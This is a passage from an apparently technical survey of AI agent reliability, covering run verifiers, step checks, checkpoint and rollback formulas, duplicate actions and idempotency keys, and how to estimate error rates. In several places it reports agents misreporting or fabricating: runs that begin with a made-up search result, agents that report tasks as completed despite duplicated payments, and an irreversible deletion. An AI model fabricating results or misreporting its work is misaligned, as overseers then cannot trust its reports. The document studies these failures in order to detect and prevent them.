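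Most agent work doesn't meet these conditions. Two good edits to the same program rarely match word for word, so a system would need another model to decide whether they are equivalent, and that model can be wrong. Voting on groups of steps also takes more attempts, because the chance that two attempts match exactly shrinks with every step in the group. Meyerson and colleagues report a preliminary extension in which models also vote on how to divide up a task. It reached 95% success at multiplying six-digit numbers, a much more constrained task than open-ended work.

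### Choosing among finished runs

When steps are hard to compare, an agent can attempt the whole task several times and let a verifier choose the best run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested this with five runs by GPT-5.5 on each Terminal-Bench task. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, choose the run raised this to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, because all five runs failed on the remaining tasks. Gemini achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

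Scout, a model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs, is a verifier of this kind. It has four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The researchers first trained it to imitate written analyses that marked each step of a run as correct or incorrect, then rewarded it for labels that matched the human ones. For failed runs, the main part of the reward was the share of correct steps it recognized multiplied by the share of wrong steps it recognized. A model that labelled every step as correct would therefore score zero on this part, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it half the maximum score.

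To choose a run, Scout estimates the probability that each candidate is correct, and the system keeps the one with the highest estimate.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one attempt | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Selection by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Selection by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Selection by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

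Rahman and colleagues describe these results as gains from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench gain is large, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so it amounts to seven or eight more successes. On SWE-bench, the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of tasks. Scout solved six more of the 500 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

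Scout helped more on Terminal-Bench, probably because most of its training runs came from there. On BixBench, whose bioinformatics tasks were not part of its training, Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

A verifier that works well in one field can work poorly in another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% success, compared with about 81% when AI judges picked the answer. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge.

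Selection also requires several complete runs. The candidate sets had five runs per task on Terminal-Bench and about three on SWE-bench. In a disposable test environment, rejected runs waste only computing time. An agent that books flights can't make five bookings and keep the best, so it would have to generate candidates in a simulation or choose among plans before acting.

### Checking every step or only the result

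A developer can use the same verifier after every step or only at the end. The table compares the two for p = 0.99, d = 0.9 and a = 0.05. If the final check rejects a run, the agent starts again from the beginning.

| Task length | Accepted result is right, every step checked | Steps taken | Accepted result is right, only the end checked | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 99% | 11 | 99% | 12 |
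| 100 steps | 90% | 106 | 85% | 243 |
| 500 steps | 59% | 531 | 6% | 4,736 |

For a ten-step task, a single check at the end works as well as checking each step. At 500 steps, fewer than one run in 100 is free of errors. The final check still rejects 90% of the bad runs, but it accepts far more bad runs than good ones. Checking every step works much better because the agent discards an error before later steps depend on it.

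This comparison favours step checks because it assumes that the verifier detects errors equally well after each step and at the end of the run. A wrong step often looks reasonable at the time, and untrained judges rarely identify where a run first went wrong, even after reading the whole run. If step checks caught only half of all errors, they would give 59% success over 100 steps, compared with 85% for the final check. A final check can also test directly whether the agent reached the goal, so harmless errors don't count against the run. If it caught 99% of bad runs, 98% of accepted 100-step runs would be right, but the agent would need 282 steps on average.

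Checking every step of the 100-step task saves 137 steps of the agent's work compared with checking only the end, but it takes about 106 checks instead of two or three. It therefore reduces the total work only if a check takes less work than about 1.3 steps. A program that inspects a file easily meets that condition, but a person who reads every action usually doesn't. A developer can also check the work and save its state after each stage, so that after a rejection the agent repeats one stage rather than the whole run.

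Irreversible actions, such as the deletion in the PocketOS run, need a check beforehand whatever the schedule for other steps.

### Which checks could have reached real failures

To find out which kinds of check matter most, Wang and colleagues had their AI annotator identify the checks in each of the 95 failed runs that would have had access to the error and could have acted on it. Most runs have several such checks, so the middle column adds up to more than 95. The last column counts the runs for which the annotator judged that check the most direct.

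| Check | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Goals and limits fixed before the run | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
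| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

These figures are judgements about what might have worked. The researchers describe the estimate as "not a measured intervention", because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

A check that could reach an error might still miss it. If a judge could reach 74% of failures and flagged them at the rates untrained judges flagged failed software runs in TRAVERSE, it would catch only 24% to 61% of all failures. Those judges also flagged many correct runs, and a study of failed runs can't measure the harm from such false alarms.

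The figure for tests is low because nearly all the runs were attempts to answer research questions, which rarely come with a test that an agent can run. In software work, tests are often available and easy to repeat, and they provide evidence from outside the agent's reasoning. But they still miss errors that their writers didn't think to test for, as HumanEval's original tests did.

Recording the source of every fact applied to only about half as many runs as an independent judge did, but it was the most direct check in more runs than any other method. Most of those runs began with a fabrication, such as a result for a search the agent never made. A program can reject a claim that has no source without checking whether the claim is true, so it can catch a plausible invention that a second model might accept. It would still accept a false claim that has a real source.

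## Checkpoints and rollback

Without checkpoints, an agent has to start again when a verifier rejects its finished run, even if only one step in a thousand was wrong. A checkpoint is a saved state of the work, and a rollback is a return to that state after an error. Checkpoints don't change how many errors the agent makes per step, but they let it redo part of the run after an error instead of the whole run.

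### Expected work with and without checkpoints

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 1,000-step task right 99% of the time, and a perfect check at the end shows whether every step was right. The chance that every step is right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the agent starts over after each failed check, it will take about 23 million steps on average to pass.

Now suppose the agent runs the check after every ten steps. If the work passes, the agent saves the state and continues. If not, it returns to the last checkpoint and redoes the ten steps. All ten are right 90.4% of the time, so each segment takes 1.106 attempts on average and the whole task takes about 1,106 steps. In general, a task of N steps in segments of L steps takes an average of

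N/p^L

steps. Without checkpoints, L equals N and the work grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a fixed L, a task ten times as long takes only ten times the work.

If each round of checking and saving takes as much effort as C steps, the average total rises to N(L + C)/(L × p^L). The table gives this average for the 1,000-step task.

| Steps between checkpoints | Total if checkpoints are free | Total if each costs one step |
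|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 2,020 |
| 5 | 1,052 | 1,262 |
| 10 | 1,106 | 1,216 |
| 20 | 1,223 | 1,284 |
| 50 | 1,653 | 1,686 |
| 100 | 2,732 | 2,759 |
| 1,000 | 23 million | 23 million |

An agent that saves a checkpoint after every step spends as much effort on checkpoints as on the task. If it saves one every 100 steps instead, it has to redo most segments, because 63% of attempts contain an error.

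The best spacing lies between these extremes. For each step of useful work, the agent spends C/L on checkpoints. It also makes q errors, each of which costs a whole segment, so it spends about qL on repeated work. The sum C/L + qL is smallest when the two parts are equal, at

L ≈ √(C/q)

For C = 1 and q = 0.01, the best spacing is 10 steps. A rough estimate of q is enough, because the total work changes little near the best spacing. Using 5 or 20 steps instead of 10 adds about 4% or 6% to the work, respectively.

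Operators of large computers have long used a similar formula, which goes back to Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) and Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). In the notation used here, their best spacing is about √(2C/q), or 14 steps in the example. The extra factor of 2 arises because Young and Daly considered machine failures that stop a job at once. Such a failure strikes halfway through a segment on average, so the job loses only half a segment, as Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues explain in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024). An agent that discovers its errors at the end-of-segment check loses the whole segment. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues extended the Young and Daly formula to this case in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*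 (2014) by adding a check before each checkpoint.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that the best checkpoint spacing stays about the same when errors are noticed late, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the spacing and the system can tell which checkpoint is still good. Each error then adds the same extra time wherever the checkpoints are. The delay affects the best spacing in the agent example because a longer segment also means a longer wait for the check.

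Saving an agent's state often takes much less effort than checking it, because saving may only involve recording which files have changed, while a check may require a second model or a person. Aupy and colleagues recommend taking several checkpoints for each check in such cases. When a check fails, the system checks the saved states to find the latest good one. If an error's effects persist, the system can test the middle checkpoint first and halve the range each time, so searching 16 checkpoints takes about four checks.

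### Wrong states saved as good

The analysis so far assumes a perfect check. If the check misses errors, the agent will sometimes save a wrong state as good. The previous section's formula for accepted steps also works for segments, with p^L in place of p. The table applies it to 1,000 steps in segments of ten, assuming no false alarms. The last column doesn't include the work of checking.

| Share of bad segments the check rejects | Chance that the final result is right | Average steps taken |
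|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 35% | 1,094 |
| 99% | 90% | 1,105 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1,106 |

The amount of work is nearly the same in every row, though slightly lower with a bad check because the agent redoes fewer segments. A developer who monitors only the cost of runs would therefore not notice that the check is bad.

Checking more often doesn't solve this. In 1,000 steps the agent makes about ten errors, and a check that detects 90% of errors misses one of them on average. The chance of missing none is about 37%, and checking after every step gives 36%. Only a better check or a more accurate agent can raise this figure much.

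If a check misses an error, the next checkpoint will contain it. A later check may detect the error, but when the agent returns to that checkpoint and redoes the segment, it fails the same check again. In the website run, the error from step 2 was not discovered until step 23. If the harness had saved the state every ten steps after confirming that the new pages existed, the checkpoints at steps 10 and 20 would both have preserved the wrong folder, and the agent would have had to return to the start.

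Researchers in high-performance computing call an error silent if it changes a result without crashing the program, as when cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies checks that can miss a recent error but always detect one that has been in the computation for D iterations. Its simplest method splits the computation into segments of D − 1 iterations and keeps two checkpoints. If the check passes at the end of a segment, the checkpoint from the start of that segment must be good, because any earlier error would be old enough for the check to detect. The program can then overwrite the older checkpoint. If the check fails, the program goes back to the older checkpoint, since the newer one may contain the error.

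This guarantee depends on knowing D, and nobody knows a maximum for agents. Some errors leave no trace until the task ends. Without a maximum, the alternative is to keep more checkpoints. Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk that an error outlasts all of them. If a system keeps the last k checkpoints, spaced T steps apart, and the delay in noticing an error follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the risk for each error is at most

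e^(−(k−1)T/μ)

In Wang and colleagues' Who&When runs, failure came an average of about 18 steps after the error, which gives a rough value for μ. With checkpoints ten steps apart, the risk that every kept checkpoint was saved after the error is up to 33% if three are kept, 11% if five are kept and 0.7% if ten are kept. The true risks with many checkpoints are probably higher, because the gaps varied more than an exponential distribution predicts. Disk space is cheap enough for most agents to keep every checkpoint, which removes this risk, but finding a good checkpoint is still a problem.

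### What restoring an agent can repair

Rolling back helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues had their AI annotator judge, for each of their 95 failed runs, whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. The annotator judged that it would have been in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, task brief or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. In the other four, the error had reached state that the agent shared with others.

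The annotator also listed the controls that would have both detected each error and reached the affected state. Checkpoints were listed for only one run, presumably because they can't detect errors and need something else to trigger the rollback.

The figure of 35 may be too low. Language models don't give the same output every time, so an agent that returns to the moment before it made a bad plan might make a better one. But if its instructions were already wrong at the checkpoint, they will still be wrong after the restore. The formula N/p^L gives too low a number in such cases, because an agent that always misreads the same instruction would redo the segment forever.

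Several products already let people return an agent to an earlier state. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor and the agent frameworks LangGraph and Google ADK. Newer research systems let the agent decide when to go back and have it note what went wrong. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), for example, the agent can call a rollback tool at any step but must give a concrete reason. Its instructions suggest rolling back when it keeps repeating actions without progress or realizes that it relied on a wrong assumption.

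### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It runs between the agent and its workspace, the folder of files the agent works on. Before each model decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint containing the context (the text the model has received so far) and any changes to the files.

When the agent decides that it is stuck, it calls a rewind action. AgentRewind shows it a list of checkpoints, each with a summary of what the model wrote, which tools it used and which files changed after that checkpoint. The agent picks one and writes a note to use after the rewind, for example about which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead. AgentRewind then restores changed and deleted files and removes new ones. It also restores the earlier context from its log, without running the model or the tools again, and adds the notes from all previous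 rewinds.

One of the test tasks shows why this can work better than the alternatives. The agent had to fix a library for reading astronomy images and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. Under two strategies, the agent fixed the library on its first attempt but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files.

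When the agent simply continued, it wrote new malformed files that didn't match the originals and finished with nine of the ten requirements met. A second strategy reset the whole workspace after each rejection and told the agent what had happened before. Each reset restored the six files but also discarded the repaired library, and the agent never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repaired library, recovered the original files, used the right mode and met all ten requirements.

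Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. A run ended in failure if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, including those for versions of AgentRewind with one part removed.

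| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No notes from earlier attempts | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than an agent that couldn't rewind. If the rollback restores only the context, the agent forgets changes that are still in its files, so the rollback itself contaminates the run. If the agent loses its notes, it can repeat the same mistake, as Wang and colleagues expected of a restored agent.

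In a more direct comparison, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one twice from the same state. Both copies received a message that they had failed repeatedly and should try a different approach. The ordinary agent completed 8% of the tasks, and the one with AgentRewind completed 30%. As Dokme and colleagues also found, knowing about an error wasn't enough to repair it. AgentRewind let the agent return to an earlier state, which gave it a way to do so.

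The gain on other tasks may be much smaller. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, which is about four more tasks out of 89 and could be due to chance. MettleBench favours rollback in one respect, because many of its tasks involve operations that the tasks' own tools can't undo, although every task also has a solution without rollback. In the tests, the agent was also told when it had failed and which requirement to look at, whereas an agent working alone would often have to notice the problem itself. The researchers set no limit on steps or computing cost, so the results don't show how much the improvement would cost a user.

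### Effects outside the workspace

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. If the agent has sent an email or charged a card, a rollback removes the action from the agent's context but doesn't undo it, and restoring the external system is rarely possible. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) leaves checkpoints out of its comparison of recovery methods, partly because an agent can't take a snapshot of a remote payment or cloud service.

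A rollback can add to the damage, because the agent may repeat an action it has already completed. Suppose a 1,000-step task includes one payment in every ten steps, and the agent makes the payments before it checks each segment. With p = 0.99 and a perfect check, it would make about 11 extra payments with ten-step segments and 173 with 100-step segments. The formula for the best spacing does not account for these repeated actions. It is safer to check the work just before each outside action and save the state just after it, so that no rollback returns to a point before a completed payment.

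This rule works only if the agent has confirmation that the payment went through. Sometimes its request times out. The service may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and the reply got lost. The agent then risks paying twice if it tries again, or not paying at all if it gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine recent models. In most runs, one of the agent's requests failed in a chosen way, and a program counted how often each action took effect. The six strongest models almost never repeated an action when only the reply was lost (0.5% of runs), because they checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. They duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was still in transit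 and took effect 90 seconds later, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In the last case, the agent gets a normal success message, so it has no reason to suspect a problem.

Checking for an existing charge before retrying can't prevent duplicates when the original request is delayed. If the agent searches the list of charges and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the request was lost or is late. Li proves that this limit applies to any strategy based only on what the agent can observe. A strategy that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend the request, and if the original was only delayed and arrives after the resend, it will produce a duplicate.

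Waiting solves the problem if the maximum delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a program held back repeated requests for at least 120 seconds, then checked whether the original had taken effect. This raised the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour achieved only 84%, and an average run took 50 minutes of simulated time. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute on their own before trying again created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were waiting for a listing they thought was slow to update, but the request itself was late.

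Agents duplicated 13% of the actions that they couldn't look up afterwards, compared with 28% to 31% of similar actions that they could look up. Agents without a listing to consult usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened, while those with a listing trusted it even though it was out of date.

In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. These rates come from runs with a planted fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models created markedly more duplicates, while the strongest did about as well as before.

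Sah and colleagues found far more duplicates when an action completed but its reply was lost. They ran each of 12 business workflows in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the reply was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases where the normal run had succeeded. Under the simplest method, which repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, 58.4% of runs produced one.

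The gap between 0.5% and more than 50% probably comes more from the retry method than from the models. In LIMBO, the model decided what to do after a timeout and usually checked first. The simple method in UndoBench repeats the call without checking. Li also tested automatic retries, which cut the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. A harness with automatic retries can therefore cause duplicates that a model that checks first would have avoided.

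### Idempotency keys

A service can prevent duplicates by accepting idempotency keys, which are unique labels that the agent attaches to its requests. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. The agent can therefore repeat a request with the same key until it gets a reply, without having to know whether the first attempt went through.

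Li compared two versions of the services. In the original version, only two services accepted keys, and only for some of their actions. In the other, every action that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table shows the share of runs with duplicates for four of the models, including one weaker model.

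| Fault | Original services | Keys for every such action |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action completed late | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half completed | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key or changed it. When the original request was late, agents sent it again with the same key 432 times and never created a duplicate. In the 56 cases where the first request had no key, 68% led to a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

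In UndoBench, keys helped little at first because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognized them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered from a lost reply in 33.2% of cases with keys and 21.5% without them. When Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 workflows, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

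Keys for individual calls don't help with an action that stops halfway. In four UndoBench workflows, the fault struck while a change was in progress, leaving behind a partly created database table or a lock file in a git repository. Neither simple retries nor keys led to any recoveries. Checking the current state before retrying worked in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new version of a service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. In the git workflow, the leftover lock file blocked every later attempt, and the agent had no suitable way to remove it. In LIMBO, half-finished batches were easy to repair because the services could continue a batch under its old key. The service has to offer that feature, because the agent can't create it by labeling its calls.

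Rollback makes keys harder to use because a language model rewrites its requests each time. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money and then returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It rewrites the request with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new transfer. This can happen in LangGraph, for example. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph reruns all later model and tool calls when it resumes from an earlier checkpoint.

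Calculating the key from the request doesn't fully solve this. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and the approximate time. If the model rewords an email or tries again much later, the key changes and the service sends a second copy. Sah and colleagues leave out the time and use the task and the exact content. Their keys stay the same after a delay but still change when the wording does. If a customer wants to make two identical payments, the service will make only one.

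Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a second attempt. For this to work after a rollback, the harness has to store the keys and a list of the outside actions the agent has already taken where the rollback can't erase them, and show the list to the restored agent. Otherwise, an agent restored to a point before it sent an email will have no record of sending it, unless its notes mention the email.

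## Estimating the quantities for a real agent

Two agents each complete 37% of their 100-step runs. The first gets 99% of its steps right and never repairs an error. The second gets 95% right but repairs 80% of its errors. In the one-chance model, the unrecovered-error rate is h = q(1 − dr), which is 0.01 × 1 for the first agent and 0.05 × 0.2 for the second. Both equal 0.01, so the agents have the same survival probability at every task length. A developer who records only whether runs succeed therefore can't distinguish the two agents, however many runs they do.

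The difference matters when conditions change. If both agents moved to a system without the tests that exposed the second agent's errors, the first would still complete 37% of its runs, but the second would complete only 0.6%. Improving repair enough to raise dr by ten percentage points would cut h by a tenth for the first agent and by half for the second.

The quantities p and dr are not separately identifiable from success rates, and neither are d and r. For example, detecting 80% of errors and repairing all of those gives the same product dr as detecting all errors and repairing 80%. To estimate each quantity separately, a developer has to inspect the runs and plant errors in some of them.

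| Quantity | What to record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate q | The first mistake in each run | First mistakes divided by the steps up to and including them |
| Detection rate d | Errors planted at known steps | Share that the agent notices in time |
| False-alarm rate a | The same tasks with nothing planted | Share of correct steps that the agent flags |
| Recovery rate r | Errors that the agent knows about | Share that it repairs |
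| Severity | Every harmful action, in successful runs too | How often it happens, what it costs and whether anyone can undo it |

### Labelling first mistakes

Before labelling anything, the developer has to write down what counts as a step and what counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues tested their labelling instructions on 20 runs, found 14 points where the categories didn't fit, such as runs with a correct answer but a faulty process, and revised the instructions before continuing. Broad categories work better than fine ones. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI judges sort mistakes into 88 types, the judges agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.30), but much better on the ten families that the types belong to (0.66).

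Once the first mistakes are known, the error rate is

q ≈ (runs with a mistake) / (steps up to and including the first mistake, or to the end of a clean run)

Of the ten 23-step website runs described earlier, nine were clean and one went wrong at step 2, so this method gives one mistake in 9 × 23 + 2 = 209 steps, or 0.48%. The formula p^N then gives a 90% chance of a clean run, which matches the nine clean runs out of ten.

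Small labelling errors matter when mistakes are rare. If an annotator wrongly marks 0.5% of correct steps as errors, an agent with a step accuracy of 99.5% will appear to have 99%, and its predicted chance of an error-free 100-step run will fall from 61% to 37%. The estimate also depends on which step is marked as the error. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the start of the error before the step that human annotators had called decisive. If every run goes wrong, marking the error at step 12 instead of step 6 halves the estimated error rate.

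About 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied have no single turning point, so their first-mistake analyses leave these runs out. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 runs and annotators find a first mistake in only 23 of the 40. A model that treats the other 17 as free of mistakes will predict at least 77% success, although the agent succeeded only 60% of the time. The developer should count these failures separately and add their rate to h. Forcing annotators to choose a first mistake would make the model fit, but their choice would often be arbitrary.

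Crashes also need a separate label. In the Magentic-One runs where a content filter stopped the directing agent and the harness then returned a made-up answer, the human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of 25 cases. A developer who estimated step accuracy from those annotators' labels would count a harness fault as agent errors. To estimate p, it is better to count the steps before the crash and treat the run as cut short. In estimates of the whole product's reliability, the crash still counts as a failure because the user got a wrong answer.

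### Planting errors

Waiting for natural errors is a slow way to measure detection, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce that way. Fault injection instead creates errors on purpose. A program sits between the agent and its tools, changes a chosen response and records the change. The developer then compares these runs with unaltered runs of the same task.

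The developer also has to decide how long the fault lasts. The test system in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) alters the first call to a chosen tool and follows a set rule for later calls. If the fault disappears after one call, an agent that blindly retries will recover every time. If it persists, the agent has to find another way to do the task. The same agent can therefore have a high r when the fault is brief and a low r when it persists.

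A planted error tests detection only if the agent could have discovered it. He et al. accept a fault for their benchmark only if the agent can use its normal tools to find contrary evidence before it first relies on the false information. The evidence has to concern the same record and come from a source that the fault hasn't altered.

The detection rate depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. In the test with a false report that an airline booking had changed, 40 of 141 runs (28%) never relied on the report. Only 57 runs looked up the booking in time, and the same 40 runs make up 70% of those. The 70% measures how well the agents used the evidence once they had it. The 28% is closer to the d in the survival formula, because failing to look is one of the main ways an agent misses an error.

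A developer can measure r separately by telling the agent about the error. This may give a lower r than the agent has in practice, since the errors it would have noticed without being told could be easier to repair.

Planted tool faults are also an imperfect substitute for an agent's own mistakes, because an agent that checks its work is more likely to repeat its own error than one made by a tool. Hu and colleagues and Dokme and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting agents from saved states that contained the agents' own errors, but this method requires a collection of failed runs.

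Large tests usually rely on an AI judge, which adds its own errors. In *AgentCheck*, a judge labeled the planted fault as having spread in 52% of runs on average. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit because some of those labels may be false positives.

### How many clean steps a claim needs

If each step fails independently with probability h, the chance of n steps without a failure is (1 − h)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for h gives

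h ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n steps can therefore say with 95% confidence that h is below about 3/n. A claim that h is below 0.001 needs about 3,000 steps without a failure.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If the true h is 0.0005, half the permitted rate, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a failure. Longer tests that allow a few failures are fairer, provided the developer fixes the test length and the number of failures allowed in advance.

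| Failures allowed | Steps needed to show h below 0.001 | Chance that an agent with h = 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |

These numbers are too low if steps within a run are dependent. Suppose the 3,000 clean steps come from 100 runs of 30 steps, and the agent's main risk is misreading the instructions at the start. The test then contains only 100 trials of that risk, so the probability of a misreading could still be 3% per run. That is an average of 0.1% per step over 30 steps, but it could be 1% per step on three-step tasks.

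Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 customer-service tasks five times. If an agent passed all 130 runs and the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 2.3%. But if the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the test has only 26 independent trials, and we could be 95% confident only that the failure rate on new tasks was below 11%.

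Detection and recovery take fewer trials to estimate, but small inaccuracies in these estimates have a large effect on h. With about 150 planted errors, a developer can estimate a d and an r of 0.9 to within roughly five percentage points each. If the true values are both 0.95, h is about 0.10q, but if they are both 0.85, h is 0.28q, nearly three times as high. Counting the planted errors that remain unrepaired gives a tighter estimate of h, but doesn't show whether detection or repair needs work.

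### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks often summarize repeated attempts with one of two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability s,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k

Pass@k suits a task with a reliable test, where the user can keep the attempt that works, while pass^k suits a service that has to work every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a refund agent that succeeds in 72% of attempts. The table shows how much the agent's five-attempt scores depend on how those successes are spread over tasks.

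| How the agent reaches 72% | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 72% chance on every task | 99.8% | 19% |
| Always solves half the tasks, 44% chance on the rest | 97% | 51% |
| Always solves 72% of tasks, never solves the rest | 72% | 72% |

The formulas hold only for the first row. When the chance of success differs between tasks, pass^k is higher than s^k and pass@k is lower than its formula gives. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests using the gap between the measured pass^k and s^k as a sign that attempts share a hidden cause, such as task difficulty.

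Researchers calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, which avoids assuming that all tasks are alike. With c successes in n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With four successes in five attempts, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and estimates made that way are slightly too high on average.

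Both measures use only the outcomes of runs, so they can't separate p from dr any better than a plain success rate can.

### Fitting a chain to recorded runs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) introduced TraceToChain, which fits a Markov chain to an agent's steps as well as its outcomes. The chain has several working states and two end states, success and failure.

The program first describes each recorded step with a set of numbers, for example for the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and picks the number of states that separates the groups best. It then counts how often runs move from one state to another. If runs left state i a total of c_i times and went to state j on c_ij of those occasions, the estimated probability of that move is

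(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

where m is the number of working states and the 2 stands for success and failure. Adding 1 to each count prevents the program from treating a move as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

This adjustment can overstate the failure rate of very reliable agents. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 steps, spread evenly over five states, without a failure. The adjusted estimate of the chance of failure in each state is 1/607, or 0.16% per step. The 3/n rule, applied to all 3,000 steps, gives an upper bound of 0.1%.

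Two tests then check whether the chain fits. The first checks whether the next state depends only on the current state or also on the one before it, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts. A user should trust the chain only if it passes both. The second test ignores failed runs, so it can't show whether the chain predicts the timing of failures correctly.

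The simulations show why one test isn't enough. On 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two, the timing test wrongly accepted the chain every time, while the other test always rejected it. In the main validation, the researchers simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and tested it on the rest. Every chain passed the timing test, and the predicted chance of success by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points.

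That error is small for an agent that succeeds half the time, but too large to distinguish 99% success from 95%. The simulated runs also came from Markov chains, so the validation shows that the program can recover such a chain from noisy records, but it does not test whether agents behave like one.

The program is also hard to use for the quantities here because it groups steps by how they look. A website agent that writes a page in the wrong folder looks just like one that writes it in the right folder, so clean and contaminated steps would end up in the same state. To estimate the repair and failure rates of the three-state chain, someone would first have to label the contaminated steps.

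### Consistency, robustness and predictability

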